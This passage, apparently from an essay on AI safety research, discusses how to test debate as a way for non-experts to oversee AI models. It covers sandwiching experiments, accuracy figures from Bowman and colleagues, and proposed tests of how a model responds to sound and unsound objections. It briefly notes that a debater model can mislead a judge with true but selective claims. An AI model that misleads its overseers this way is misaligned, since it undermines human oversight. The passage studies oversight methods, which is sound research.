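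Buhl and colleagues themselves conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where a safety case helps engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, developers should use the premises to guide how they design and monitor the system, instead of collecting evidence for them after training.

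### Why success in mathematics is not enough

Researchers can use trial debates in mathematics to measure how often judges are wrong, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to subjects without an answer key. In those subjects, researchers can look for biases they already know about but may miss others.

Mathematics also has fixed definitions. In a debate about a medicine, one subclaim might use "safe" to mean that nobody died in the trials, and another to mean that there were no serious side effects. A judge who sees only one subclaim could find it true, whichever one it is, and never notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Some debate protocols penalise such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

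Some knowledge is also hard to put into an argument. An experienced researcher may correctly expect a plan to fail because many similar plans have failed, even if they can't identify a faulty step. A debater with this kind of knowledge could be right and still lose to an opponent with a neater argument.

Even when both debaters can state their reasons, a single objection may not settle the debate. One counterexample can refute a mathematical claim. For example, n = 6 refutes the claim that 12 divides n whenever 12 divides n², because 12 divides 36 but not 6. But in a debate about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, both debaters may quote genuine studies, and the judge has to decide how much weight each study deserves. A debater can influence that decision without saying anything false.

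A clear failure in mathematics would be strong evidence against debate, because a decisive objection is easier to confirm there than in most other subjects. A success would show that debate can help a judge when such an objection exists, but weighing incomplete evidence may require a different skill.

### Keeping the experts out until the end

Researchers can test debate beyond mathematics by using questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain it with Cotra's example of medical advice:

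1. People without medical training try to make a model give only sound advice. They can't ask a clinician or read medical literature.
2. They decide for themselves when the advice is reliable enough.
3. Clinicians then assess the advice.
4. The researchers improve the method and repeat the process.

The method should work at the first attempt, so that people can use it where no experts are available. If researchers try 20 versions of debate and keep the one whose verdicts best match the clinicians', they have used the clinicians' judgments to design it. The final test therefore needs new questions, preferably from another field.

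Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which people chatted with a model while answering exam questions or questions about a long story. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little to read the whole story. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
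| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote by people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In one small experiment, people and a model working together without debate did better than either did alone, so debate has to beat ordinary conversation too. Four people on each task answered 100 questions in each condition. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible in real oversight.

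Non-experts who answered questions after a conversation with a model were sometimes much too confident. On the exam questions where their weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A sandwiching test would count against debate if non-experts agreed with the experts no more often than after a conversation, or if they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Bowman and colleagues consider debate well suited to such tests, because even a normally helpful model has to make a misleading case when it defends a wrong answer.

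Experts may disagree on contested questions. Researchers can measure how often by asking two separate panels before the test. If the panels agree on only 80% of the questions, a judge who matches one of them 80% of the time has done as well as another panel would. On some questions, such as how much risk a patient should accept for a chance of a longer life, experts can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Agreement with experts then doesn't measure whether a verdict is true, and success on factual questions can't show that either.

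### Testing the reasoner alone

To test whether debate makes a model more self-critical, researchers could train one copy against a critic, train a second alone with the same problems, computing budget and source of reward, and leave a third untrained. They would then remove the critic and give all three copies the same drafts on a new subject to review, telling each copy that it had written them earlier. Because the drafts are the same, a copy can't do better just by making fewer mistakes in its own writing.

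A test should compare two copies of a model, one trained by debate with a critic and one trained alone. It should count the errors each copy finds and the correct steps it wrongly changes when it isn't prompted to look for mistakes. If the copy trained alone did as well, the critic would have added nothing. If the debate-trained copy did better only on the subject it had practised, it would have learnt something useful, but not a general habit of self-criticism. If its advantage appeared only when a critic was present, developers would have to keep the critic after training.

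A separate test should measure how the model responds to objections. It should include sound objections to wrong answers, unsound objections to right answers, and unsound objections to wrong answers. Without the third kind, a model could pass by abandoning the answers it was least sure of. For the flawed proof about 12, an objection of the third kind would be that 12 might not divide n². The proof's conclusion is wrong, but so is the objection, because the problem states that 12 divides n².

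Here are invented results for two models:

| How often the model gives up its answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, sound objection | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answer, unsound objection | 35% | 75% |
| Right answer, unsound objection | 15% | 15% |

The two models have the same figures in the first and last rows, so a test without the middle row would rate them equally. Model A responds mainly to the reasons given, while Model B gives up most of its wrong answers whatever the objection. If debate training raised the figures in the first two rows by the same amount, the model might become more accurate, but that would be evidence against the claim that it had learnt to weigh objections.
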